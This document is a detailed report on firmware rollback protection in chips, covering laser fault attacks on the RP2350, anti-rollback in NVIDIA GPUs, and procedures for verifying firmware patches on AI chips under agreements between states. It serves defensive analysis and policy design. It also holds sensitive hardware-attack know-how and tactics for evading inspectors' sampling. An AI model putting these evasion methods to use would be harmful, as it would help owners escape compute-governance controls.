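Raspberry Pi revised the RP2350 after its competition. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team of the crypto-wallet maker Ledger, defeated a permanent setting on A4, the revised chip, and described the work in *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026).

The RP2350's owner can turn off debugging by permanently setting bits in the chip's antifuses. Debugging would otherwise let someone with a cable stop the processor and read its protected memory. But the chip also has a register that lets trusted software turn debugging back on, overriding the antifuses.

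The researchers located the register by looking for the faint light that transistors give off when they switch, then set the necessary bits with laser pulses at two nearby positions. This gave them debugging access to the protected part of the chip, and after a reset they read out a secret from the antifuses. The antifuses that turn debugging off still held their original values.

To prepare the chip, the researchers removed the back of its package so that infrared light could pass through the silicon to the transistors. This broke the chip's ground connection, which they replaced with a copper wire. They also soldered the chip to a test board. They estimate that the laboratory equipment costs about $250,000.

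The RP2350 has an anti-rollback counter. According to the documentation for RS-Key, a firmware project for the chip, the counter has 48 one-time-programmable bits, which the boot ROM compares with the firmware's version. Ledger Donjon did not attack or lower this counter, and did not report loading an old firmware version.

The result is still relevant to such counters. An attacker can defeat a permanent setting through a vulnerable circuit that can override it, so an inspector should look for overrides as well as fuses. Someone who can stop the processor and write to its protected memory could probably bypass the version comparison and run old firmware.

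Two of the team's other laser attacks in 2026 came closer to the version check. In Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, the team bypassed a security chip's firmware signature check and ran its own firmware, but the chip's hardware-protected secrets remained secure. Tropic Square, the manufacturer, confirmed that the flaw affects every production version in the field. In *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, a single pulse changed the outcome of one conditional check on a wallet card with a high security certification. A version comparison is also a single conditional check, unless the designer repeats it.

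None of this shows how hard the same attack would be on a large AI chip. IOActive (2025) measured the RP2350's silicon at about 5.5 square millimetres, and the chip is made with a 40-nanometre process. A data-centre processor is much larger and has much smaller transistors, so finding the right ones and hitting only those with a laser would probably be harder.

### Cost per chip and visible traces

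A hostile owner with thousands of chips cares less about the price of the first success than about the cost of repeating it.

| Attack | Cost per chip | Damage | Visible traces | Does one success help with the next chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch boot ROM flaw | Very low, over USB | None | None on the on-board storage | Yes, the same attack works on every unit with that ROM |
| usbliter8 | Very low, with a reusable board | None reported | Probably none after a normal restart | Yes, on every A12 and A13 |
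| Misreading the RP2350's antifuses | Low, with equipment well under $1,000 | Slight, if any | Possibly marks where the equipment touched the board | Partly, since the method carries over but each chip needs its own connection |
| Ledger Donjon's laser attack | High, with skilled work on each chip | Package opened and chip remounted | Obvious to anyone who sees the chip | Partly, since the position of the register carries over but the preparation does not |

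The $250,000 for the laser laboratory is a one-time cost, which works out to $25,000 per chip over ten chips and $250 per chip over a thousand. At a thousand chips, ruined chips may cost more than the laboratory. If each chip is worth $30,000 and the preparation destroys one in ten, the owner loses one chip for every nine successes, which adds about $3,300 to the cost of each success.

An attacker could also spend much less on a laboratory than the $250,000 that one team's equipment cost. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection* describes a laser rig that a Finnish security company designed for less than $500, and Courdesses' result shows that home-built equipment can be enough for a small chip.

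Tangem, which makes the wallet cards, argued that such attacks make little economic sense because a thief would spend $250,000 and ruin cards while practising, without knowing whether a stolen card held $50 or $50 million (The Hacker News, 2026). This argument does not apply to an owner attacking their own AI chips, who knows what each chip is worth and may have spares to practise on.

The total also depends on how long the effect of a successful attack lasts. A fault that skips a version comparison works for one boot, so the owner would have to repeat it after every restart. This is easy with a USB device that stays plugged in, but hard with a laser that needs the chip on a laboratory bench. An attack that yields the chip's root seed only has to succeed once. A copy of the boot ROM's code may be even more useful, because the owner may find a flaw in it that works on every chip of that model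 without a laser.

### Countermeasures

Makers can add detectors that reset the chip when its supply voltage is abnormal. The RP2350 has only four, as IOActive points out, and a laser can disturb a small area without affecting them. Electromagnetic pulses can also be too local to trigger them. A team that Raspberry Pi hired found that even voltage faults went undetected often enough at the highest sensitivity to make attacks feasible. One reason, according to *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), is that the designers had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock, but one of the bootloaders ran on a slower one.

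Repeating important checks forces the attacker to cause several faults in one attempt. If a fault succeeds once in a thousand attempts, two independent faults succeed together once in a million. At a thousand attempts an hour, the average wait would rise from one hour to about six weeks. But the team hired by Raspberry Pi caused two faults in one attempt with reasonable reliability, so the second fault was much easier to cause than in this calculation.

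Redundant checks also have to cover the whole path a request takes. The RP2350 carefully checked the type of a restart request when it arrived, but the code that carried out the request relied on that earlier check. Marius Muench, another winner, used a voltage fault in that later code to start unsigned software.

A maker can also disable interfaces that an attacker could use. Raspberry Pi recommends turning off the RP2350's USB bootloader to block one of the attacks, though this prevents firmware updates over USB. Such a lock must take effect before an attacker can use the port, which is difficult if the flaw is in the boot ROM's own recovery mode.

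Seals can show that someone has opened a machine, though they do not prevent an attack. According to the wallet maker Coinkite, researchers who carried out an earlier laser attack on one of its products destroyed the welded case, removed the security chip from the board, stripped off its plastic and ground down the silicon. An inspector who examined the device could hardly miss this damage. An attack over USB would leave a seal on the case intact, so the ports would need seals as well. The owner could also destroy a chip in a laboratory and report it as faulty, unless inspectors insist on seeing the remains.

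Inspectors also have to look inside the device. Zetter (2026) reports in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* that an authorised reseller in Malaysia sold Ledger wallets containing hidden hardware implants, which thieves used to take around $102 million. The case did not involve old firmware, but it suggests that people can use a device without noticing that someone has opened it.

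Only new silicon can completely repair a flaw in the boot ROM, unless the maker has factory corrections like Nintendo's. Elektor lists four security flaws that Raspberry Pi fixed in the A4 revision, which Ledger Donjon later defeated with a different attack. No revision is listed as fixing the ion-beam method of reading antifuses. Raspberry Pi had already sold over half a million Pico 2 boards when it announced A4, according to its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*.

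Replacing hardware on that scale takes years, if the owner agrees to it at all. Meanwhile, a verifier can reject every chip of the affected model, since the maker's certificates identify individual chips. This also excludes honest owners, who have no update that would make their chips acceptable again.

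## Version protection in AI accelerators

Most of the attacks described so far were on server processors, phones and small controllers, but companies train and run large AI models mainly on accelerators, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA advertises rollback protection for these chips but explains little about how it works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) draws on scattered documents and experiments to describe how the GPUs protect customers' data, and fills the remaining gaps with informed guesses.

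### A security chip beside the GPU

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, can include a separate security chip on its card, which NVIDIA calls the CEC. According to the product brief for the H100 NVL card (NVIDIA, 2024), the CEC authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU boot from it. The brief lists rollback protection, key revocation and remote attestation among the CEC's functions, but does not specify where the CEC stores the minimum firmware version or who can raise it.

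The brief also gives the lowest supported release of the CEC's own firmware, as does an earlier H100 brief from NVIDIA (2022). Both list it in a compatibility table beside the supported Windows and Linux drivers, so it is a support requirement and does not show that the hardware refuses older releases.

NVIDIA's previous generation, Ampere, shows that rollback protection can work without the CEC. During a CEC shortage, NVIDIA offered six Ampere cards without the chip. Its *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* lists what customers would lose.

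| Function | Card with a CEC | Card without a CEC |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware rollback protection | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware attestation | Yes | No |
| Revocation of signing keys | Yes | No |

At least part of Ampere's rollback protection is therefore in the GPU itself, where an owner cannot remove it by tampering with a neighbouring chip. But a card without a CEC cannot prove its firmware version to anyone else. An inspector can tell from the part number whether a card has a CEC.

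The H100 may work similarly. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* describes a boot chain that starts with the CEC "if present" and continues through three processors on the GPU. If the GPU does its own version check, an owner who bypassed the CEC would still have to defeat that check.

The CEC also needs patches, which can be awkward to install. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes an update that failed because the server's secure boot was on, which made Linux block the direct hardware access the installer needed. Dell tells operators to turn off secure boot, update the CEC, and turn secure boot back on.

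### The processor that starts the GPU

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs contain a Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts before the rest of the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the startup sequence.

1. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM.
2. The driver, which runs on the server's main processor, waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot.
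3. The driver sends the FSP the memory address of the next firmware, called the FMC, with its hash, its signature and a public key.
4. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.
5. The FMC authenticates and starts GSP-RM, the firmware that the GPU uses during normal operation.

The FSP enforces the signature check, and the driver only delivers the files. An owner can modify the driver to send different firmware, but the FSP should reject anything without a valid signature. The FSP must also verify that the public key is NVIDIA's, since otherwise an owner could sign their own firmware and send their own key with it. The documentation does not explain how the FSP does this.

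It also does not mention a version comparison. To downgrade an AMD Epyc server, the owner has to write old firmware to flash memory, but on these GPUs the driver supplies the FMC from the server's main memory. If neither the FSP nor the FMC compared versions, an owner might be able to restore old firmware just by installing an older driver package.

The FSP also lets software change settings such as the confidential-computing mode without a firmware update. A GPU with current firmware may therefore have its protections turned off.

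### A separate signature for each fuse version

The Linux driver gives clearer evidence of version fuses in Ampere GPUs. On these GPUs, the driver loads a security program called FWSEC from the card's firmware memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* shows that one FWSEC image can contain several signatures, along with a field listing their versions. Driver code by Courbot uses this field to choose a signature:

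1. The driver reads the version stored in the GPU's fuses for this program.
2. It looks for a signature with exactly that version.
3. If it finds one, it copies the signature into the image. If not, it reports an error and stops.
4. It loads the image into the GPU, where the boot ROM verifies the signature.

Suppose an image has signatures for versions 2, 3 and 4.

| Version in the fuses | What the driver does |
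|---|---|
| 1 | Stops, because there is no matching signature |
| 2 | Uses the first signature |
| 3 | Uses the second signature |
| 4 | Uses the third signature |
| 5 | Stops, because there is no matching signature |

If NVIDIA raises the fuse version to 5, this image no longer has a usable signature. A newer image can include signatures for versions 3, 4 and 5, so the same release works on GPUs with different fuse values. The driver looks for an exact match, whereas most of the schemes described earlier check that the firmware's version is at least the minimum.

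A hostile owner can delete the driver's check and insert one of the old signatures, so only the boot ROM can enforce the version. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* confirms that the hardware verifies the signature on the most privileged firmware but does not explain how the fuses affect the result. The fuses probably do affect it, since separate signatures for each fuse version would otherwise serve no purpose.

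The boot ROM verifies only the most privileged programs. On Ampere, it verifies a program called Booter, which then verifies GSP-RM. A version check in the ROM would therefore not stop an owner from loading an old GSP-RM unless Booter also checked its version.

On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver no longer loads FWSEC or selects the signature, so this part of the driver's code is not evidence of how the H100 checks versions. The FSP may use version fuses in a similar way.

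### Who raises the minimum on a server

NVIDIA documents a minimum security version for the switch trays that connect GPUs in large systems. Its manual for the trays' management controller defines this minimum as the lowest security version that can be installed. The manual lists security chips for five components: the management controller, the CPU, a programmable chip and two network switches. It lists none for GPUs.

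An administrator can read each component's minimum over the network. The manual's sample output includes one action for raising the minimum and another for revoking signing keys. The entry mentions no automatic increase, which suggests that an administrator has to raise the minimum separately after installing a fix. NVIDIA's DRIVE computers can raise theirs during boot.

In the sample output, the management controller's minimum is 1, and 57 of its 64 signing keys have been revoked. Revoking keys is similar to the remedy AMD suggested for Naples.

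A remote verifier cannot rely on the minimum firmware version that the management controller displays, because the owner administers that controller. The security chips can produce signed measurements that include a nonce, but the manual does not specify whether these cover the minimum version.

For complete GPU servers, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, last updated in July 2026, includes a procedure called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", and NVIDIA's guide for the Blackwell-based DGX B200 (2025) has a chapter with the same title. NVIDIA evidently expects customers to return to earlier releases sometimes. However, "forcing" may override only the update tool's preference for newer releases, not a security minimum.

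### Failed downgrades

A failed downgrade does not prove that a chip has rollback protection. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX H100 and H200 reports that after an operator installs firmware bundle 26.07.2, an attempt to return to an earlier bundle fails for the retimers, the chips that clean up signals between components. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation. Both bundles contain the same retimer firmware version, so the chip cannot be rejecting the firmware for having a lower version.

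The same page warns that upgrades and downgrades can fail partway through, and that the management controller may occasionally list the wrong firmware version during boot. It advises operators to retry a failed upgrade or downgrade. An inspector should therefore repeat a failed downgrade and find out which component rejected the file and why.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives a more promising sign of rollback protection. It says that on multi-GPU Hopper boards running Secure AI, rolling back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA has not tested the rollback and will not help if it goes wrong.

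### What attestation reveals

An H100 in confidential-computing mode can sign a report of its firmware measurements, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for each release. The compatibility matrix lists the status of these reference values, and one possible status is CERTHOLD. In certificate systems, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA can apparently use this status to warn verifiers about a release without changing any GPU.

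Fuse settings can also affect the measurements. NVIDIA says in an attestation advisory that it repairs some Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses to turn off faulty memory channels permanently. This changes the GPU's measurements and can make attestation fail with some driver versions, which is another innocent reason for a failed check. The advisory does not establish that the minimum firmware version is one of the fuse settings that affect the measurements.

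NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains the measurements for the ConnectX-8 network chip in more detail. The first measurement gives the version of the running firmware, and others give hashes of its code and configuration. A verifier can use the first to reject old releases, but it doesn't show the minimum version the chip will accept.

The table compares what NVIDIA's documents and the Linux driver show.

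| Product | Rollback protection claimed | Where the minimum is stored | Evidence available to an outsider | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere cards with a CEC | Yes | Fuses in the GPU for FWSEC; location in the CEC not stated | Driver code and firmware attestation | None cited in NVIDIA's notice |
| Ampere cards without a CEC | Yes | Fuses in the GPU for FWSEC | Driver code, but no firmware attestation | None cited in NVIDIA's notice |
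| H100 NVL | Yes, in the CEC | Not stated in the product brief | Signed measurements | Validation of H100 cryptography, and experiments on confidential computing |
| Switch trays | Yes, through a minimum security version | Not stated in the manual's entry | Unsigned reading of the minimum, and signed measurements | None cited in the manual's entry |

The validation in the H100's row is to FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the GPU passed at Level 2. This is useful evidence about the GPU's cryptography, but it doesn't show that the GPU rejects old firmware. A direct test would be to raise the minimum SVN and then try an older signed version, but the tester would need to know which H100 releases have different SVNs.

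### The RTX 3060 mining limit

In 2021, NVIDIA could no longer enforce a mining limit on the RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, because it had signed and released software without the limit. Cryptocurrency miners were buying many of the cards intended for gamers, so NVIDIA had designed the RTX 3060 to run at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining. NVIDIA said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware worked together to keep users from removing the limit.

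In March 2021, NVIDIA released a developer test driver that accidentally included internal code without the full restriction on cryptocurrency mining for the RTX 3060. On some computers, the card could then mine at full speed. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and its signature was still valid. In May, NVIDIA began selling RTX 3060 cards with a revised chip that required a newer driver. The withdrawn driver did not work on the new cards, but owners of the original cards could keep using it.

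The leaked driver had a higher release number than NVIDIA's ordinary drivers at the time, so this was not a downgrade attack in the usual sense, and a rule that rejected lower release numbers would not have stopped it. To block it with a minimum version, NVIDIA would have had to give the corrected drivers a higher SVN and then raise the minimum on every card, but miners had no reason to install an update that raised it.

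Attestation would not have helped either, because a miner does not need a verifier's approval to use a card. The same problem affects proposals to restrict AI chips through firmware licences. If a maker signs a version without the restriction, every chip that accepts it can run unrestricted until its minimum version rises. Makers therefore need to protect development releases as carefully as public ones. They can sign development releases with a key that chips on sale do not accept, or make each release work only on specified test chips.

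### Accelerators from other makers

NVIDIA's documents do not show how version protection works in AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. AMD's server processors are also a poor guide to Instinct. BadFuse and MilanLaunchy relied on details of Milan's boot ROM and fuse hardware, so Instinct may have neither Milan's flaws nor its version-bound keys.

For any of these chips, an inspector would also need to know who controls the signing key. Google designs its TPUs and owns the ones it runs in its own data centres. If it also controls the firmware signing key, it can give old, flawed code a new SVN and sign it again, and the chip would accept the code because its version number meets the minimum. A government that could direct Huawei to sign firmware would have the same option with Ascend chips. Anti-rollback fuses restrain an owner only if someone else controls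 the signing key. Otherwise, a verifier has to compare the firmware's hash with those of versions that an independent party has examined.

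## Keeping chips patched under an agreement between states

Suppose two rival states agree to run only patched firmware on their AI chips. The firmware might record which models the chips train, or stop training that exceeds an agreed limit. Either state could gain by secretly restoring an older version with a flaw that lets it switch these controls off. The other state would want evidence that this had not happened, but the chips are in its rival's data centres.

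### Petrie's licensing design

An agreement between states would need many of the steps described in James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. In his design, a regulator issues licences, each a small signed file that allows one chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero until it receives another licence.

To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip has to record the licence's number where the owner cannot rewrite it. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, and a chip may have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last just over eight years with monthly licences but less than two years with weekly ones.

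An owner could escape the scheme by loading firmware that predates licensing. Petrie therefore asks owners to raise the chip's minimum firmware version when they first install the licensing firmware, and then to prove this through attestation. On new chips, the maker raises the minimum at the factory.

Raising the minimum firmware version once does nothing about flaws in later releases, so states that agree to keep chips patched must repeat the procedure after every serious flaw.

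The design also depends on trusting whoever signs the firmware. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, so only the maker's signature protects it. Someone with the maker's signing key could sign firmware that replaces the regulator's key or omits the licence check. The United States may accept this if it trusts the American company that holds the signing key, but it would have less reason to trust a company under a rival's control.

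### Updates that owners cannot skip

Later proposals would use hardware to enforce updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip, and would block the chip if the owner had not installed an update for, say, three months.

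*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how licences could enforce firmware updates. Each licence would specify the lowest firmware version the chip may run, and the chip would stop if its version was lower or its licence had expired. The owner could deliver licences by any channel, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

The length of the licence determines how long an owner can ignore a fix. With three-month licences, an owner could install SVN 5 up to three months late. Shorter licences mean more work for operators, although a one-way data link could deliver the licences automatically without letting any information out. If the chip measures time by counting clock cycles, an owner could leave it idle to save the remaining licence time.

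Even if a licence sets a minimum firmware version, the chip still needs one set in fuses. The guarantee processor's own firmware compares the version numbers, so if an older version of that firmware is flawed, an owner who reinstalls it may be able to skip the comparison. *Technical Options* therefore lists secure boot with rollback protection among the features the processor needs.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider an agreement without forced updates, in which states report their firmware versions and face retaliation if they fall behind. Without rollback protection, a state could report the new version and then return to the old one. Rollback protection could instead tempt a state to delay its own update until the others had finished, because it would then be the only one still able to break the new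 rules.

These processors do not yet exist for AI chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on the secure boot, fuses and attestation that chips already have. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest one such measure, a firmware update that would limit chips to approved functions and include rollback protection.

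### A procedure for each fix

When a maker fixes a serious flaw, the states could take six steps.

1. Register every chip that the agreement covers.
2. Agree on the fixed firmware and a deadline.
3. Install the fix and raise each chip's minimum version.
4. Collect a fresh attestation report from every registered chip.
5. Inspect a random sample of chips in person.
6. Deal with chips that cannot be updated or return no report.

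Aarne and Petrie suggest starting registration with a census of chips based on makers' records and any government registries. Each entry should include the chip's identifier, owner and location, and the certificate for its attestation key, so that one chip's attestation can't be passed off as another's. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. The registry has to be nearly complete, because inspectors can't select a chip for inspection if they don't know about it.

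**Version and deadline.** The agreement should give the SVN and hash of every component in the fixed release, because a hash can reveal an altered file that has the right SVN. Both states should try the old version on a few updated chips to confirm that it no longer boots. A common deadline limits the advantage of updating last. The states could reduce that advantage further by updating in matching batches, such as a tenth of their chips each week.

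The verifier sends each chip a nonce and checks the chip's report for the running version and, if included, the minimum version. The minimum matters more because it restricts every later boot. If a data centre has no outside connection, staff can carry the challenges and reports in and out, but then the verifier can't demand an answer within minutes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests other evidence of continuous operation, such as electricity meter readings or a hardware counter that rises whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

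**Inspection.** An owner who has extracted the chips' keys could forge their reports, so inspectors need to check some reports against the hardware. In Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors choose chips by identifier and the operator gives them access. For a firmware agreement, they would look for signs of tampering, send a nonce through their own equipment, and try to start the old firmware version. The last test catches a chip that reports the right minimum version but does not enforce it.

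Some chips will fail for innocent reasons, and a state could use the same reasons as excuses. The agreement should settle in advance how to treat such failures.

| Problem | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| The chip has no rollback protection, or its fuses are full | Challenge it often, watch it with cameras, and set a date for retiring it |
| A boot ROM flaw lets the owner bypass the version check | Stop relying on its reports, and store it under seal or watch it continuously |
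| The chip does not report by the deadline | Count it as unpatched until inspectors have examined it |
| The owner says the chip has failed | Have inspectors identify it and watch its destruction |
| The owner says the chip is lost | Count it towards a fixed limit on missing chips |

Lost chips are the hardest case, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". A state could move chips to a secret data centre and claim that they disappeared in transit. If the chips need licences, the regulator can refuse to renew the licences of any that are missing. Without licences, the other state can only set a limit on the losses it will tolerate. A limit of 0.1% on a fleet of 100,000 would allow 100 chips to go missing.

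### How many chips to inspect

Random checks can reveal large-scale cheating even if inspectors see only a small part of the fleet. Suppose a state has N chips and has secretly reverted m of them to the old firmware. Inspectors choose k chips at random, without choosing any chip twice. The chance that they miss every reverted chip is

C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a large fleet, this is close to (1 − m/N)^k. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) uses the same formula for checking parts of an AI model file. According to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), this kind of sampling underlies many inspection systems, including that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

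If 1% of the chips have been reverted to old firmware and inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they find no reverted chips is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Fleet size makes little difference to the number of checks needed. For the same 95% chance, inspectors need 258 checks in a fleet of 1,000 and 299 in a fleet of a million. The share of reverted chips matters much more, as the following figures for a fleet of 100,000 show.

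| Reverted chips | Share of the fleet | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

Sampling therefore suits checking promises about large-scale computing, which takes many chips. It is poor protection against someone copying a secret AI model out of its protected environment, which may take only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie note.

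Inspectors can spread the checks over time. Three monthly rounds of 100 checks give the same 95% chance of finding a reverted chip as one round of 300, as long as the reverted chips stay reverted. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, studied a similar scheme for finding forbidden training runs. In that scheme, using fewer chips for longer improved a state's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would sample each chip more often.

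The states also have to decide how to respond when an inspection finds a single chip on old firmware. If honest mistakes leave 0.1% of chips on old firmware, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 26% of the time. Treating any such chip as proof of cheating would therefore lead to a false accusation in about a quarter of inspections. A better response is to investigate that chip and draw a larger second sample.

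### How an owner can defeat the sample

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips and that every check on a reverted chip exposes it. Aghara, Jarman and Joyce, writing about nuclear inspections, distinguish two requirements for detection, that inspectors select a defective item and that their measurement then identifies the defect.

If the owner chooses the sample, inspection cannot detect a downgrade. A state that has reverted 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to older firmware still has 99,000 patched ones, and it can present 300 or 3,000 of those without any risk of being caught.

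A state can also evade detection with only partial control over the sample. Suppose inspectors choose one of ten equally large data centres at random and check 300 chips there. If the state keeps all its reverted chips in one centre, the inspectors have only a 10% chance of visiting it. They should draw chip identifiers from the whole registry, even though this means more travel.

Letting the owner excuse chips from inspection has a similar effect. If 1% of a fleet's chips have been reverted, a random sample of 300 will contain three of them on average. An owner who may withdraw up to three chips as "under repair" can remove every reverted chip from the sample about 65% of the time. Inspectors should seal any withdrawn chip and examine it later, and should not accept a substitute.

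An owner can also let inspectors choose any chips, then restore the patched firmware on those chips before the check. The table shows how this affects 300 checks when 1% of the fleet has old firmware.

| Share of selected bad chips that the owner restores in time | Chance that inspectors find one |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| 90% | 26% |
| All | 0% |

In the last row, even checking the whole fleet would find nothing. If the owner had never raised the minimum version on some chips, it could also blow the fuses on the ones selected for inspection before inspectors reached them. Those chips would then stay patched, but the other reverted chips would remain hidden.

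The time between naming a chip and checking it therefore has to be shorter than a restart takes. Inspectors could reveal the identifiers only after arriving and watch the selected machines until the test. This is hard with hundreds of chips at many sites, so they might need to work through the list in small batches. Owners will also want time to remove confidential data, and they could use it to change the firmware. Aarne and Petrie suggest monitoring the machines with cameras and making chips log when their power goes on and off, with owners explaining any gaps. The log helps only if the old firmware cannot alter it.

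### States that buy chips and states that design them

A state that buys all its AI chips from a foreign company cannot normally sign firmware for them. It can restore an old signed version, attack the hardware, or look for a flaw in the current version. It might also steal the company's signing key or recruit an employee who can sign a modified version. Petrie warns about both. If the theft of a key were discovered, the company would have to retire that key. If the state has neither the key nor such an employee, fuses and attestation work as the earlier sections describe, and the state's main obstacle is the cost of physically attacking each chip.

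A state that designs its own chips may control the company that signs the firmware. It could tell the company to re-sign the flawed code from SVN 4 as SVN 6, and chips that require at least SVN 5 would boot it. Anti-rollback fuses can't prevent this, because the chip relies on the signer to number firmware honestly. The state could also write new firmware with a hidden way around the controls.

Attestation is weaker too, because the same company may issue the certificates for the chips' keys. It could certify a key that it keeps on an ordinary computer, then use that key to sign reports for a chip that does not exist or that runs something other than what is reported. Baker and colleagues add that malicious firmware that helps measure itself may hide its own faults. They suggest taking a sample of chips and physically examining the memory that holds the firmware that runs first.

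Inspectors would also need to check the chip's circuits for a hidden override. Baker and colleagues describe removing a chip's layers one at a time, scanning each with an electron microscope, and comparing the result with the published design. This destroys the chip, so it suits only small samples. For newly made guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and inspectors would still have to recognise the fault.

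### Joint signing

One way to limit a designer's control over firmware is to require several states to sign each update. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each chip leaves the factory with the public keys of all the approving states and accepts an update only if all of them have signed it. *Technical Options* describes a more general rule, in which signatures from any k of n approvers are enough.

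The choice of k is a compromise between stopping bad firmware and getting good firmware approved. With five approvers, the possibilities are as follows.

| Signatures required | States needed to approve bad firmware | States needed to block a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every state's signature gives each state a veto, which can prevent cheating but can also protect it. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that discovers a flaw and uses it to free its own chips from the rules. That state could keep using the flaw by refusing to sign the fix. The agreement could require fewer signatures for a narrow security patch than for a change to the rules, but the states would then have to agree on which changes count as narrow.

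Chips already on sale usually run only firmware signed by their maker. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to revoke the maker's key and give the verifier the authority to approve firmware. The states could instead transfer that authority to a key they control together. Revoking the maker's key in this way would also stop every old version signed with it from booting, but only if the chip has a suitable spare key and no undisclosed one. Inspectors would have to check this, since Shen and Qin found fuses for an alternative public key in AMD's Milan processors.

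Joint control is largely untested for AI chips. Ansari found no prototype for a related proposal, in which several parties must approve each large training run. Ansari also lists unanswered questions, such as what happens when a party does not respond.

### Release logs and independent builds

Joint signatures are of little use if the signers do not know what they are signing. Each state can check the firmware by building it independently from source code shared by the maker, using the same tools and settings as the maker. If the hash of the result matches the hash of the maker's file, the file corresponds to the source code that the state has examined.

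This would expose a maker that showed its partners one program and shipped another, but it would not reveal a flaw that all the reviewers missed, including one the maker had planted. Aarne and Petrie recommend that designers justify each choice to experts from the other states, which makes a deliberate weakness harder to disguise.

Makers may refuse to show their source code to a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could simulate a correct startup inside a protected computing environment and record the measurements it produces. The verifier would then know which measurements to expect without seeing the private code. This is a weaker check than an independent build because the verifier would not learn whether the code was safe.

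A public release log guards against secret versions by listing the hash of every release, and nobody can remove or change an entry without others noticing. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes such a log for Linux software, with independent monitors that rebuild packages from source and compare the results. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that many independent witnesses also sign each update. One threat it considers is a government forcing a company to sign a compromised update for particular users. If devices accept only updates with the witnesses' signatures, the company can't keep such a release secret.

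A log alone does not stop a state from loading an unlisted release onto its own chips. Either the boot ROM must require proof that the release is in the log, which existing ROMs generally do not, or the verifier must reject any report whose firmware hash is not in the log. The verifier's check works only if the reports are genuine, and a state that designs its own chips may be able to forge them.

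Monitors can check a release after publication, whereas requiring independent builds to match before distribution delays every update. The states could combine the two methods by distributing an urgent fix once it is in the log. They would then raise the chips' minimum version only after the independent builds match, because they can replace a bad release but cannot undo a blown fuse.

These measures are most practical if the firmware and the security processor are already open source, as with Caliptra and OpenTitan. None of them prevents a state with its own factories from making new chips without the controls. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could gradually leave an agreement even if its existing chips enforce it.

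### Foreign control of updates

A government may object that accepting updates from abroad lets other states decide what its computers can do. Some proposals do give outsiders that power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes ways for its Executive Council to disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept the leverage it would give whoever controls it.

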